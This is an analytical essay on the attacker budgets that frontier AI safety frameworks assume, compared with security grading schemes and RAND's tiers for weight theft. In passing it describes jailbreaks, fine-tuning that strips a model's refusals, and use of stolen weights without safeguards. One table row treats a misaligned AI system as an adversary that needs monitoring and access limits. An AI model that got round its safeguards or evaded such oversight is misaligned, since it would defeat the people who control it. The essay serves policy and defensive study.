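# What resources frontier safety frameworks assume a threat actor will spend

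## Why a capability threshold depends on what an attacker can spend

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer states which abilities of its most advanced models would be dangerous and what it will do when they appear. These frameworks cover severe dangers, such as help with chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or AI systems that automate AI research. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first framework in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one. Twelve developers had published theirs by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models.

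Most frameworks set capability thresholds, which are described levels of ability. If a model reaches one, the developer must strengthen its protections before releasing the model, and sometimes before training it further. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, discusses other possible triggers. The amount of computing used in training is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. The estimated probability of a given harm is much more relevant, but there is little historical data from which to estimate it. Capability thresholds fall between the two in both relevance and ease of measurement, and they have become the most common kind. The Forum concedes that a threshold based on capability alone can fail to account for how people will actually use a system.

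Much of what it can miss is the attacker. An attacker, or threat actor, is a person, group or state that would use or steal a model to cause harm. The attacker's budget is all the money, computing, time, people, tools and skill they bring to the attack.

One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers AI systems that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and then use, chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic gives an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as an example of such a background. The threshold therefore specifies the attacker's skill but not their money, time or equipment. The same model might enable science graduates with a year, a rented laboratory and half a million dollars to build a working weapon, but not bring graduates with a laptop, a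 subscription and some free evenings anywhere close to one. Whether the model has crossed the threshold then depends on which group the testers had in mind.

Almost any claim that "the model can do X" is incomplete unless it specifies who is using the model, with what tools, in how many attempts and at what cost. A model that can find a serious flaw in a web browser may do so on the first try for a teenager, or once in a thousand tries for a specialist who can tell the real flaw from 999 false alarms. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, find that developers' cyber thresholds often don't specify whether the model must automate an attack in the hands of a novice or an expert. They also object that developers treat thresholds as yes-or-no lines and attach no probabilities to them. The two criticisms are closely related, because estimating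 the probability that an attack succeeds requires first specifying what the attacker can spend.

Many thresholds also measure uplift, meaning how much the model improves an attacker's chance of success over what the attacker could do without it. The common wording in the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) concerns people with "limited scientific expertise" and compares the model's help with "other available resources". Those resources are the baseline, and they need specifying too, because last year's AI models make a more demanding baseline than a search engine and textbooks. The Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes the choice between a baseline fixed at some past date and one that moves with the technology. A fixed baseline is consistent, but a developer that keeps to it may lose ground to less careful rivals. With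 a moving baseline, a series of models that each add a little to what was already available can raise the danger a great deal without any one of them crossing the threshold, which the Forum calls "risk creep".

### Five resources that change what a model achieves

Money and compute come first because an attacker can use them to get most other resources. Compute here mainly means inference compute, the computing used to run a model, often measured in tokens (pieces of text read or written). An attacker with more of it can let the model reason for longer, run many copies at once, or repeat a task until something works. Money also pays for fine-tuning, further training that changes how a finished model behaves. Fine-tuning can make a model better at one kind of task or remove its tendency to refuse dangerous requests. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) warns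 that even attackers with relatively few resources can get past safety training, through basic fine-tuning or through jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals).

Time matters in two ways. First, an attacker with six months can work through a long chain of steps, and when one fails, find out why and try again. Testers often have much less time before a release. Second, techniques for using a model improve after its release, and a patient attacker can use the better ones without having to develop them. The Frontier Model Forum notes that abilities out of reach at launch may come within reach months later, as users find better prompts and build better tools.

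Scaffolding is the software around a model that lets it use tools, keep notes, retry and work through long tasks. A model may fail at a network intrusion when it can only answer one question at a time, but complete it when it can run commands, read the results and try again. Scaffolding can also combine several models. If one is good at generating ideas and another at working out the details, an attacker who combines them may solve a problem that neither could solve alone. Testing each model separately would not reveal this.

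An expert knows what to ask, notices when an answer is wrong and repairs the step that failed, so an expert with a model will usually get further than a novice with the same model. But uplift, the improvement that the model provides, doesn't always increase with expertise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model raises a novice's chance of success from 0% to 1%, a science graduate's from 5% to 40% and a specialist's from 80% to 85%. The specialist is the most dangerous of the three, but the model helps the graduate most. A developer that tests only novices, or only specialists, would see little uplift and might conclude that the model is safe.

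The remaining resources are materials and access. Some harms require things that text can't supply, such as a laboratory, restricted chemicals, a pathogen sample, or existing access to the target's network. The Frontier Model Forum lists this as one limit of benchmark tests, which can overstate the danger because they ignore how hard it is to get hazardous materials and specialised facilities. Access to the model also matters. Someone using a chat service faces the developer's filters and can lose the account, while someone who has the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can run the model freely and remove its safeguards through further training.

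These resources partly substitute for one another. An attacker with money can hire experts, and good scaffolding, once published, can make up for a lack of skill. A description that specifies only one of the five, usually expertise, therefore fits a wide range of attackers.

### What repeated attempts buy

The effect of a larger budget is easiest to see when an attacker can simply try again. Suppose a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each attempt. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, k of them all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

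pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

*Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) describes repeated sampling, in which a model makes k attempts at a task and each attempt succeeds with probability p. If p is 2%, a single attempt has a 98% chance of failing, but 100 independent attempts have about an 87% chance of producing at least one success (1 − 0.98^100). The attacker has paid for more attempts with the same model. If every attempt has the same price, k is the attacker's budget divided by that price.

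Small tests can easily miss this. A tester who makes ten attempts at the same task will see no successes about 82% of the time, and may well report that the model cannot do it. Even a tester who sees some successes will get figures that are too low on average if they put the observed success rate straight into the formula. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, proposed a correction that is now standard. The tester makes n attempts, of which c succeed, and computes 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The correction requires n to be at least as large as k, so to learn what an attacker can do in 100 attempts, the tester must make at least 100 attempts or extrapolate from fewer.

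The 87% is only a rough estimate because real attempts are rarely independent. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) lists independence as a critical assumption behind the metric, which holds when a model answers the same prompt afresh each time. Attackers learn from failures, which raises the odds that the next attempt succeeds, but they also alert defenders, which lowers those odds.

Targets also differ. Suppose the 2% is an average over many targets, of which one in ten gives the model a 20% chance per attempt and the rest give it none. A hundred attempts then almost always succeed against the vulnerable targets and never against the others, so an attacker facing a random target succeeds about 10% of the time, not 87%. In general, the chance that n attempts all fail is the average of (1 − θ)^n over the distribution of success rates θ (*When More Sampling Hurts*, 2026). If θ follows a beta distribution,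 a flexible family of curves for proportions with two parameters, α and β, this average has an exact formula. For α = 1 and β = 49, which keeps the mean at 2%, it reduces to 49 / (49 + n). A hundred attempts then all fail with probability 49/149, about 33%, so the attacker succeeds 67% of the time. Any spread in success rates around the same mean lowers the attacker's chance below 87%, by an amount that depends on the shape of the distribution, which testers have to measure. That is why *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a distribution of success rates across problems instead of a single p.

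The formula also counts a success if any one of the k attempts works, so it describes an attacker who can tell which one worked. This condition matters when comparing cyberattacks with biology, because an attacker can usually test a software exploit by running it, whereas checking a single laboratory protocol may take weeks of work and scarce materials. An attacker who cannot check might settle for the answer the model gives most often, but then more attempts do not guarantee success. *When More Sampling Hurts* shows that as the sample grows, the most frequent answer converges on the model's most probable answer, whether or not that answer is right.

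### Where the attacker's budget enters a framework

Developers make assumptions about attackers at three separate points, and it is easy to mistake one for another.

A capability threshold includes an assumption about whom the model helps. Anthropic, for example, refers to people with "basic technical backgrounds." If a developer assumes too weak an attacker, a model can greatly help a better-equipped group and still fall below the threshold.

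An evaluation tests whether a model has reached the threshold, and it depends on an assumption about how hard an attacker will try. Testers use prompting, tools, further training or more compute to get a model to show its full ability, which they call elicitation. Too little elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. Too much is a less serious mistake, but it can trigger expensive protections against an attack that nobody has the resources to carry out. The Frontier Model Forum advises testers to match their effort to what the relevant attackers could realistically achieve with their resources, but developers can accept this principle without giving any figures. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer a fairly good mark, 75%, for tying its elicitation effort to the resources of the attackers it has in mind, but notes that the developer could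 say more about what those resources are.

The protections a developer needs also depend on which attackers they must stop. Some protections, such as refusals, filters and account bans, guard the product, and others guard the weights against theft. Their strength depends on the attacker's resources, because most safeguards increase the resources an attack requires without making it impossible. For certain kinds of malicious request, the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart.

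A single framework can assume different attackers in different places. In Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons covers help to "low to medium resourced actors". Google says it seeks to add suitable scaffolding and inference compute when it evaluates models, but acknowledges that others "may put significantly more effort into eliciting capabilities" than its own testers. For the weights of a model that reaches the threshold, it recommends a security level based on a scale from RAND, a research organisation that also grades attackers from amateurs to leading states. That level adds measures against insiders and "well-resourced non-state external actors".

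A framework may be consistent even if it assumes different resources for attackers who misuse a model and attackers who steal it. The people who would gain most from a model's help with a weapon may be unable to break into Google, and the people who could break in may have little need of the help. But a capable thief can sell the weights or post them online, which gives attackers with almost no budget the model without its safeguards. Whether the assumptions are compatible depends on how likely that is. A developer has to argue that they are, because this does not follow from the threshold.

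## How security practice grades attackers

Anyone who certifies a bank card, guards a nuclear plant or chooses the length of an encryption key has to decide how strong an attacker to plan for, because nobody can afford protection against every attacker. Security engineers and regulators have recorded these decisions for decades. Some of their schemes add up points, some describe the attacker in words, and some specify a sum of money. RAND's scale, which Google uses for its recommended security levels, combines descriptions with sums of money, and it is easier to judge when compared with the older schemes.

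### Points for what an attack requires

Common Criteria (2022) is an international standard under which laboratories test the security of IT products. When evaluators find a possible attack on a product, they estimate what an attacker would need to discover it and carry it out. They score five factors, and the total is the "attack potential" that the attack requires.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
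| Elapsed time | 0 for up to a day, 1 for a week, 2 for a fortnight, 4 for a month, then 7, 10, 13, 15 and 17 for two to six months, and 19 beyond that |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10, none: the attack is infeasible |
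| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 |

Elapsed time covers finding the weakness, developing a method and mounting the attack. "Multiple experts" applies only when separate steps need experts in different fields. Knowledge of the product ranges from what anyone can find online to what only a few people inside the manufacturer know. The window of opportunity combines how long the attacker needs access with how many copies of the product they need. Less than a day of access and fewer than ten copies counts as easy, while a month or more, or a hundred copies or more, counts as difficult. Specialised equipment is anything an attacker can acquire without undue effort, such as the use of hundreds of linked PCs. Bespoke equipment may need special manufacture or may be very expensive.

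A total of 0 to 9 points is Basic, 10 to 13 is Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 is Moderate, 20 to 24 is High, and 25 or more is Beyond High. A manufacturer claims that its product resists attackers of a certain grade, and the claim fails if evaluators find a working attack that an attacker of that grade could carry out. If the manufacturer claims resistance to High attackers and a 21-point attack works, the product resists only Moderate attackers.

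The methodology includes a worked example about a terminal with a PIN of at least four digits, all different. An intruder would need 2,513 guesses on average, and the terminal's lockout limits them to 60 an hour, so the attack takes about 42 hours. The attack scores 1. It requires no expertise, inside knowledge or special equipment, and nobody controls access to the terminals.

Because the points are added together, one resource can replace another. Suppose an expert (6 points) takes three weeks (4) to carry out an attack using public information (0), moderate access (4) and specialised equipment (4), for a total of 18. Another expert with the same information and access but bespoke equipment (7) does it in under a week (1), which also totals 18. Both attacks are rated Moderate, although they would cost very different amounts of money.

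Money counts only through what it buys, not as a factor of its own. Motivation gets no points either, even though the methodology defines attack potential as a function of expertise, resources and motivation. The stated reason is that, except at the extremes, evaluators can't derive the probability of an attack from how motivated someone is. Motivation still matters indirectly, because it affects how much of their resources attackers will commit.

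The scale distinguishes finely between small attackers but barely separates large ones. A handful of experts in different fields who need seven months get 27 points for time and expertise alone, which is enough for a rating of Beyond High. A thousand such experts working for five years would also get 27. This is reasonable for a product that a laboratory has to test within a fixed period, but it makes the scale nearly useless for telling a criminal gang from a major intelligence agency.

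### Attackers described in words

IEC 62443 is a series of standards for industrial control systems, the computers that run power stations, factories and water works. It defines four security levels by the attacker that each should withstand:

- Level 1 protects against casual or accidental violations.
- Level 2 protects against deliberate violations by attackers with simple means, low resources, generic skills and low motivation.
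- Level 3 assumes sophisticated means, moderate resources, skills specific to industrial control systems and moderate motivation.
- Level 4 assumes the same sophisticated means and specific skills, but extended resources and high motivation.

Only two adjectives distinguish the attackers at level 3 from those at level 4, and the definitions attach no sum, headcount or duration to either. An engineer at a small water utility and one at a national grid operator could both write "moderate resources" and mean amounts a hundred times apart. Google's phrase "low to medium resourced actors" has the same weakness. This matters less in a plant because the standard also lists the technical requirements a system must meet at each level, and the owner can check the system against those without settling what "moderate" means.

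Nuclear regulators use a design basis threat, which describes the adversary that a site's operator must be able to defeat. A state authority writes this description, usually from intelligence about what real adversaries have done and could do, and the operator plans guards, barriers and alarms around it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's version, in section 73.1 of its regulations, describes a force of well-trained, dedicated people who are willing to kill or be killed, who know which equipment to look for and who may have help from an insider. It also covers cyberattacks. The public rule does not give the number of attackers, because the Commission puts such details in restricted documents that operators must follow.

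Two other features of the American rules are relevant to AI. The rules define separate threats for sabotage of a plant and for theft of weapons-usable material, because the two crimes involve different attackers and require different defences. They also set an upper limit on what a plant operator must defend against. The state is responsible for protecting the plant from an attack by an enemy of the United States, such as a foreign government.

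### Attackers priced in dollars

Cryptographers can grade attackers more exactly. In *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security*, Blaze, Diffie and colleagues (1996) asked how long an encryption key must be to withstand attackers with different budgets. They considered ciphers that use the same key to encrypt and decrypt, and attackers who try every possible key.

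A key of n bits has 2^n possible values, so an attacker finds the right one after 2^(n−1) attempts on average. Dividing that number by the hardware's speed gives the average search time. In late 1995, a $400 card with a programmable chip could test 30 million keys a second, so it took 2^39 / 30,000,000 seconds, or about five hours, to find a 40-bit key. A 56-bit key, the length used in the US government's Data Encryption Standard, has 2^16 (65,536) times as many values and would have taken the same card 38 years. Using more cards shortens the search in proportion, however many are added, because each can search its own share of the keys.

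| Attacker | Budget | Average time to find a 56-bit key | Key length needed in late 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker using spare computer time | Tiny | Infeasible | 45 bits |
| Hacker with one programmable chip | $400 | 38 years | 50 bits |
| Small business | $10,000 | 556 days | 55 bits |
| Corporate department | $300,000 | 19 days, or 3 hours with custom chips | 60 bits |
| Big company | $10 million | 13 hours, or 6 minutes with custom chips | 70 bits |
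| Intelligence agency | $300 million | 12 seconds | 75 bits |

Each doubling of an attacker's budget cancels out one bit of key length. The agency has 30,000 times the small business's money, which is worth about 15 bits. Once it has paid to design custom chips, it can also break a 56-bit key for $38 instead of $5,000, which is worth another 7 bits. The total of 22 bits is close to the 20 that separate the two attackers in the table. The gap between a rich attacker and a poor one was therefore more than a hundred times wider than the difference in their budgets.

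Blaze and colleagues also assumed that the computing power available for a given price doubles every 18 months, which adds about 14 bits over 20 years. Starting from 75 bits, they recommended at least 90 bits for new systems.

These figures are minimums because they assume that no shortcut exists, which the same report says cryptographers regard as a "rash" assumption. More importantly for AI, searching for a key is an unusually simple attack. The attempts do not interfere with one another, more machines always help, and an attacker working on their own hardware alerts nobody. No comparable formula converts dollars into the chance of breaking into a company or building a weapon, so someone has to estimate those chances.

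### RAND's five grades of attacker

RAND (2024) made such estimates for AI developers in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report on how to keep thieves from copying a model. It grades operations by "operational capacity", from OC1 to OC5.

| Grade | People | Skill | Time | Budget | Infrastructure and access beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | 1 | Limited professional expertise in information security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None |
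| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | 1 | Broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access to the target |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | 10 | Experienced information security professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major infrastructure, no access to the target. Insiders have far fewer resources but significant access |
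| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 | Experience in cybersecurity, human intelligence, physical operations and other fields | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state powers, such as legal cover and interception of communications |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000 | Expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades, plus state powers |

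Each grade in the table describes a single operation, which may use only a fraction of the attacker's resources. A skilled criminal group that sends out untargeted attacks is running an OC1 or OC2 operation, however rich it is. The most capable states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. The scale therefore measures what an attacker will commit to one target. A developer who plans for OC3 is predicting that no major state will care enough about the developer's model to mount an operation above that level.

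Attackers at each grade can do everything that attackers at lower grades can, and the figures are rough ceilings. The budget grows by a factor of 10, then 100, then 10, then 100 from one grade to the next. An operation with $50,000, for example, has five times the OC2 budget and a twentieth of the OC3 budget. RAND tells readers to pick the grade that fits best and to adjust their protections where the attacker they expect differs from it.

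The dollar figures also leave out most of what a state brings. A hundred specialists sharing $10 million for a year have $100,000 each, which would barely cover salaries in a rich country. The $10 million figure makes sense only alongside the last column of the table. RAND warns against judging security by the price of an attack for the same reason. A state that has already paid to find a flaw in common software can use it in many operations, so each operation costs far less than finding the flaw did. The 1996 paper deals with this by listing the attacker's budget and the cost per key separately.

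RAND cites an estimate that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million on cyber operations, roughly a tenth to a fifth of its military budget. A single operation at the budget ceiling for OC5, the top category, would cost more than that.

### From routes of attack to levels of protection

To find out what each grade of attacker could do, RAND listed 38 attack vectors, which are routes to the weights such as software flaws, stolen credentials, bribery, compromised suppliers and physical intrusion. A vector qualified if there was evidence of real-world use, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several testified to uses that were not public. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including people from government, the security industry and AI companies.

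The experts then helped to score each vector for each grade of attacker, from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high). The score is a rough likelihood that a single operation succeeds with that vector, and several conventions determine what it means:

- The victim is an average technology company with only basic security. If the vector exists to defeat a particular defence, the victim has that defence.
- Success means getting materially closer to the weights. The vector need not deliver them alone.
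- The likelihood includes whether the attacker would be willing to try, given the cost and risk.
- Where a grade contains different kinds of attacker, the score belongs to the one best at that vector. At OC3 this may be a gang for one vector and a disgruntled employee for another.

The score covers a single operation, so it understates the danger from attackers who try often. If each operation had a 10% chance of success, an attacker who ran ten independent operations would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9^10). RAND notes this effect but leaves it out of the scores.

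Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and the researchers looked for a "center of mass" of opinion instead of calculating an average. They overruled an expert who called an attack infeasible when attackers of that grade had already carried it out. Such corrections mostly raise scores, because a lack of known cases can't show that an attack is infeasible. Even so, the researchers thought their scores were more likely to be too low than too high. Many of the national security experts they interviewed said that the vast majority of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

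Security level 1 (SL1) is the protection required against OC1, and so on up to SL5 for OC5. A measure belongs in the lowest level whose attacker scores above 1 on the vector it blocks. Eight vectors score 1 for OC1 to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5, so a developer needs the measures against them only from SL4 upwards. The researchers then adjusted the lists of measures with the experts, because measures interact and because strong attackers require several layers of defence in case one fails.

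| Level | What it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts, likely | Multifactor authentication, access controls, best-effort encryption of weights |
| SL2 | Most professional opportunistic efforts, likely | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews, rewards for reporting flaws |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders, likely | Restricted software interfaces to the weights, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
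| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading states, likely | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, specialised hardware for all external interfaces, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the top states, plausibly | A completely isolated network, protection equal to that for top-secret material, eight independent layers |

The wording is weaker for SL5 than for the lower levels. SL1 to SL4 systems "can likely thwart" their attackers, while one "could plausibly" claim that an SL5 system would thwart most of its attackers. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve at the time and expected that developers would need help from the national security community to reach it. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* has since set out a design for purpose-built SL5 facilities, which accepts limited connectivity and fixed software among its trade-offs.

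The experts largely agreed about weak attackers and basic protections, but their views on strong attackers differed so much that the upper grades deserve much less trust. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about whether a company must cut access to the weights to a few dozen people at most. Most specialists would therefore recognise what a developer is promising when it promises SL2, but two competent reviewers could disagree completely about whether a developer had reached SL4.

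### Why a scale for theft does not fit misuse

RAND built these grades for the theft of model weights and explicitly excluded misuse of a model through its ordinary interface. That interface appears among the 38 vectors only as a possible route to copying the model, for example by training an imitation on its answers. A developer could therefore meet every requirement of SL5 and still have a model that gives dangerous answers to its customers.

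The grades are the best-known figures available, and their columns for people, time and budget would carry over to misuse well enough. A threshold that referred to "one person, several weeks and $10,000" would be far clearer than one that referred to a "low-resourced actor".

The other columns of the RAND table are harder to apply. Skill in the table means skill at breaking into organisations. The science graduates in the earlier example, with a year, a rented laboratory and half a million dollars, would have an OC3 budget but probably less hacking ability than an OC1 amateur. The scale doesn't measure their laboratory experience, which is what matters for a biological weapon. Prior access also no longer distinguishes one attacker from another, because the developer gives every customer access to the model.

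A thief spends most of the budget on getting the model, while someone who misuses it can get access for the price of a subscription and then spends the budget on more attempts, better tools, materials and helpers. RAND put the cost of running a stolen frontier model in 2024 at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, even the $1,000 budget of an OC1 operation buys at least 200 million tokens, so the cost of running the model is not the amateur's main constraint.

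The main difference between grading attackers for theft and for misuse is that theft grades are cumulative. An OC4 attacker can do everything an OC3 attacker can, so protecting against OC4 is always more demanding. A developer can therefore choose the strongest thief it wants to stop and ignore the weaker ones. This does not work for misuse, because uplift can peak in the middle of the scale, as it did for the science graduate who gained more than either the novice or the specialist. American nuclear regulation, which has separate threats for theft and sabotage, offers a better model than a single scale for both theft and misuse.

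### The 2026 extension to algorithmic insights

In July 2026 RAND applied the same five attacker grades to a second target, the techniques and know-how behind a model, such as a better training method. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) renames the 2024 levels "weight security levels" and adds five "insight security levels" for protecting this knowledge. A developer may choose different levels for each, for example level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights, if it thinks the weights are more likely to be targeted.

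A company can lock away model weights, which are a huge file, but an insight may fit into a few sentences of conversation. The new list has 44 attack vectors, including six specific to insights, such as former employees and people looking over a researcher's shoulder. Twenty experts took part, half of them in person at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. They judged some vectors feasible for every grade of attacker, including amateurs. These vectors depend on the defender's mistakes, such as exposed credentials or careless configuration, so knowing the attacker's budget helps very little against them.

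The scores may not mean quite what they did in 2024. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe asking the experts for yes-or-no ratings, then combining the answers and converting them to a five-point scale. A 3 could therefore mean that about half the experts thought an attack feasible, rather than that the attack would work about half the time.

The report also shows that an attacker can need resources both to steal something and to use it. A thief can run a model from stolen weights at once, but a stolen training method is useful only to a thief who has the computing power, data and engineers to apply it, or a buyer who does. The OC grades measure only the capacity to steal, not the capacity to profit from the theft.

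### Who may change the attacker

All these schemes involve judgement. They differ in what they pin down and in who can later move it.

| Scheme | What it fixes | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria | A score | The bodies that maintain the standard, and evaluation authorities for particular technologies |
| IEC 62443 | A description | The standards committees. Plant owners choose which level to aim for |
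| Design basis threat | A description, with some details secret | The state regulator |
| Blaze and colleagues | A number, with the formula behind it | Anyone who repeats the calculation with new prices |
| RAND's OC grades | Numbers within a description | RAND for its own text. Developers choose a level and may adapt it |

Whoever defines a score can change its meaning without changing its name, even though scoring looks like the most objective way to grade attackers. The Common Criteria methodology describes its point values as "not mathematically proven" and lets evaluation authorities require a different approach, as they have for smart cards. In the European version, described by the industry association GlobalPlatform (2026), evaluators use different point tables, rate the discovery of an attack separately from its use, and require 31 points before a card counts as resistant to High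 attackers, compared with 25 in the general table. "High" therefore means different things for a card and for a firewall, and the two totals can't be compared directly because they use different scales.

The process for making such changes is at least visible. According to the Common Criteria foreword, the nations that recognise one another's certificates historically maintained the standard, and a Common Criteria (2025) document lists errors and proposed corrections. The smart-card rules draw on evaluation experience and input from the card industry, according to *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2024) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Manufacturers can therefore influence how strong an attacker the rules assume, but no single manufacturer can weaken that assumption for its own product. The grades remain in use, for example in *prEN 50764:2026* (2026), a draft European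 standard for secure hardware that specifies resistance to Moderate and High attack potential.

A nuclear operator has even less freedom, since the regulator defines the threat it must defend against and enforces that requirement. AI developers have much more freedom, because a developer that cites SL3 has chosen which attacker to defend against and usually also judges whether its own protections are good enough. RAND says its levels are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and should inform a security team's decisions rather than replace them. A separate RAND study of high-risk sectors, including nuclear and chemical plants, found four elements critical to making security rules work: capable institutions, security requirements, verification and enforcement. The OC and SL scales can supply the requirements, but the institutions, verification and enforcement have to come from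 elsewhere.

Everyone can see when a published number has gone out of date, which is an advantage over a description. Blaze and colleagues also included a rule for updating their figures. RAND's grades have no such rule, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted the 2024 figures unchanged in 2026, although AI tools and falling prices had changed what an amateur could do with $1,000.

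## Anthropic's policy: a budget stated in footnotes

Anthropic has published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, and the attackers it plans for have changed several times. Anthropic's policy page, last updated on 2 December 2026, lists the current version as 3.4, which took effect on 8 July.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one, for known weapons, concerns people with "basic technical backgrounds" but does not specify their money, time or equipment. It also gives no computing budget and no baseline for measuring the model's help.

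The higher threshold covers novel weapons. A model reaches it if a "well-resourced team" could use it to design, test and spread a new agent, when the team would otherwise have to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists. The details are in four footnotes:

- The weapons are ones that could cause events comparable to Covid-19 or worse.
- A well-resourced team is, for example, a programme with millions of dollars and support from people with recent PhDs from top international programmes.
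- "Otherwise" means, for example, in a world with only the best AI models of 2023.
- The small number of specialists is, for example, hundreds.

The last figure matters because money can buy expertise. If many thousands of people knew how to design such a weapon, a team with several million dollars could probably hire one, and the model would add little. If only a few hundred do, and nearly all of them would refuse, the model supplies something the team can't easily buy. The 2023 baseline also guards against the "risk creep" that the Frontier Model Forum describes, because each new model is compared with 2023 rather than with last year's release.

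Still, the footnotes on the team, the baseline and the specialists give examples rather than limits. "Millions" could mean $2 million or $9 million, and the policy doesn't specify the team's size, how long it works or how much it spends on running the model. One team might put nearly all its money into a laboratory and $50,000 into computing, while another might spend $2 million on fine-tuning and repeated attempts. Both fit the footnote, but they could get very different results from the same model.

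Anthropic has changed its description of this attacker twice since 2025. Version 2.2 referred to "moderately resourced state programs". Version 3.0, in February 2026, gave the example of "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" and weapons far more damaging than Covid-19. Version 3.3 revised the threshold in May 2026, in Anthropic's words "to better track the threat model of concern". The threshold now includes damage on the scale of Covid-19, but it requires the model to substitute for scarce experts, where before the model only had to help significantly.

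### Stronger attackers, the same security level

For each threshold, the policy lists what Anthropic plans to do in one column and what it thinks the whole industry should do in another. Anthropic's plans rely heavily on ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), a set of protections that includes filters on weapons-related conversations and extra security for the model's weights.

| Threshold | Attackers the protections should withstand | Security recommended to the industry | Anthropic's own plan |
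|---|---|---|---|
| Known weapons | Individual users and relatively small teams | Precautions against opportunistic theft | Maintain or improve ASL-3 |
| Novel weapons | Also well-resourced and well-staffed attackers | Roughly SL4 | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | The AI system itself | Monitoring and limits on the AI's access | Report on capabilities, behaviour and monitoring |
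| Automated research | Any team, including those backed by top-tier states, and insiders up to the chief executive | Roughly SL4 | Ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development, stronger internal testing |

Anthropic's policy recommends the same security level, SL4, against both the novel-weapons team and attackers backed by top-tier states. SL4 suits the first threat fairly well, since the team's budget of several million dollars lies between RAND's ceilings for OC3 and OC4. It suits the second less well, because RAND designed SL4 to defend against leading states' standard operations, not their top-priority ones, and a state might mount a top-priority operation for a model that could automate AI research.

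Anthropic says developers should prepare for the strongest plausible attackers "not bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime", so a rival that had joined such a regime would no longer count as a threat to the weights. The assumed attacker therefore depends on safety agreements as well as on money. Feasibility may also have influenced the policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, reports that Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says standards such as SL5 aren't currently possible.

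The larger gap is between the last two columns. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry recommendations on its own, because a developer that stopped to meet them might fall behind less careful rivals. Version 2.2 had required security against state-level thieves before the company could continue with a model that dramatically accelerated AI progress. A footnote allowed the company to relax its requirements if competitors did not match them. Version 3.0 turned the security requirement into a recommendation.

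The change soon had practical consequences. In an amended securities filing in November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the automated-research threshold, based on what it expected from future models. That did not by itself oblige the company to reach SL4. Later that month, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

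The automated-research threshold also contains the policy's most exact statement about cost. One way to meet it is for models to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, which the policy defines as within a factor of five. Anthropic can evidently quantify its own resources. It knows much less about those of a weapons programme, but even a rough figure would be more informative than "well-resourced".

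### No threshold for cyberattack

Version 3.4 has no threshold for cyberattacks, so it names no cyber attacker. Version 2.2 listed "cyber operations", the ability to significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks, as needing investigation. Anthropic promised to test for this ability and to consider giving different users different levels of access, but set no threshold. Version 3.0 removed the entry. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic did not explain the removal, and suggest that the company may now think such attacks unlikely to cause a catastrophe on the scale the policy covers.

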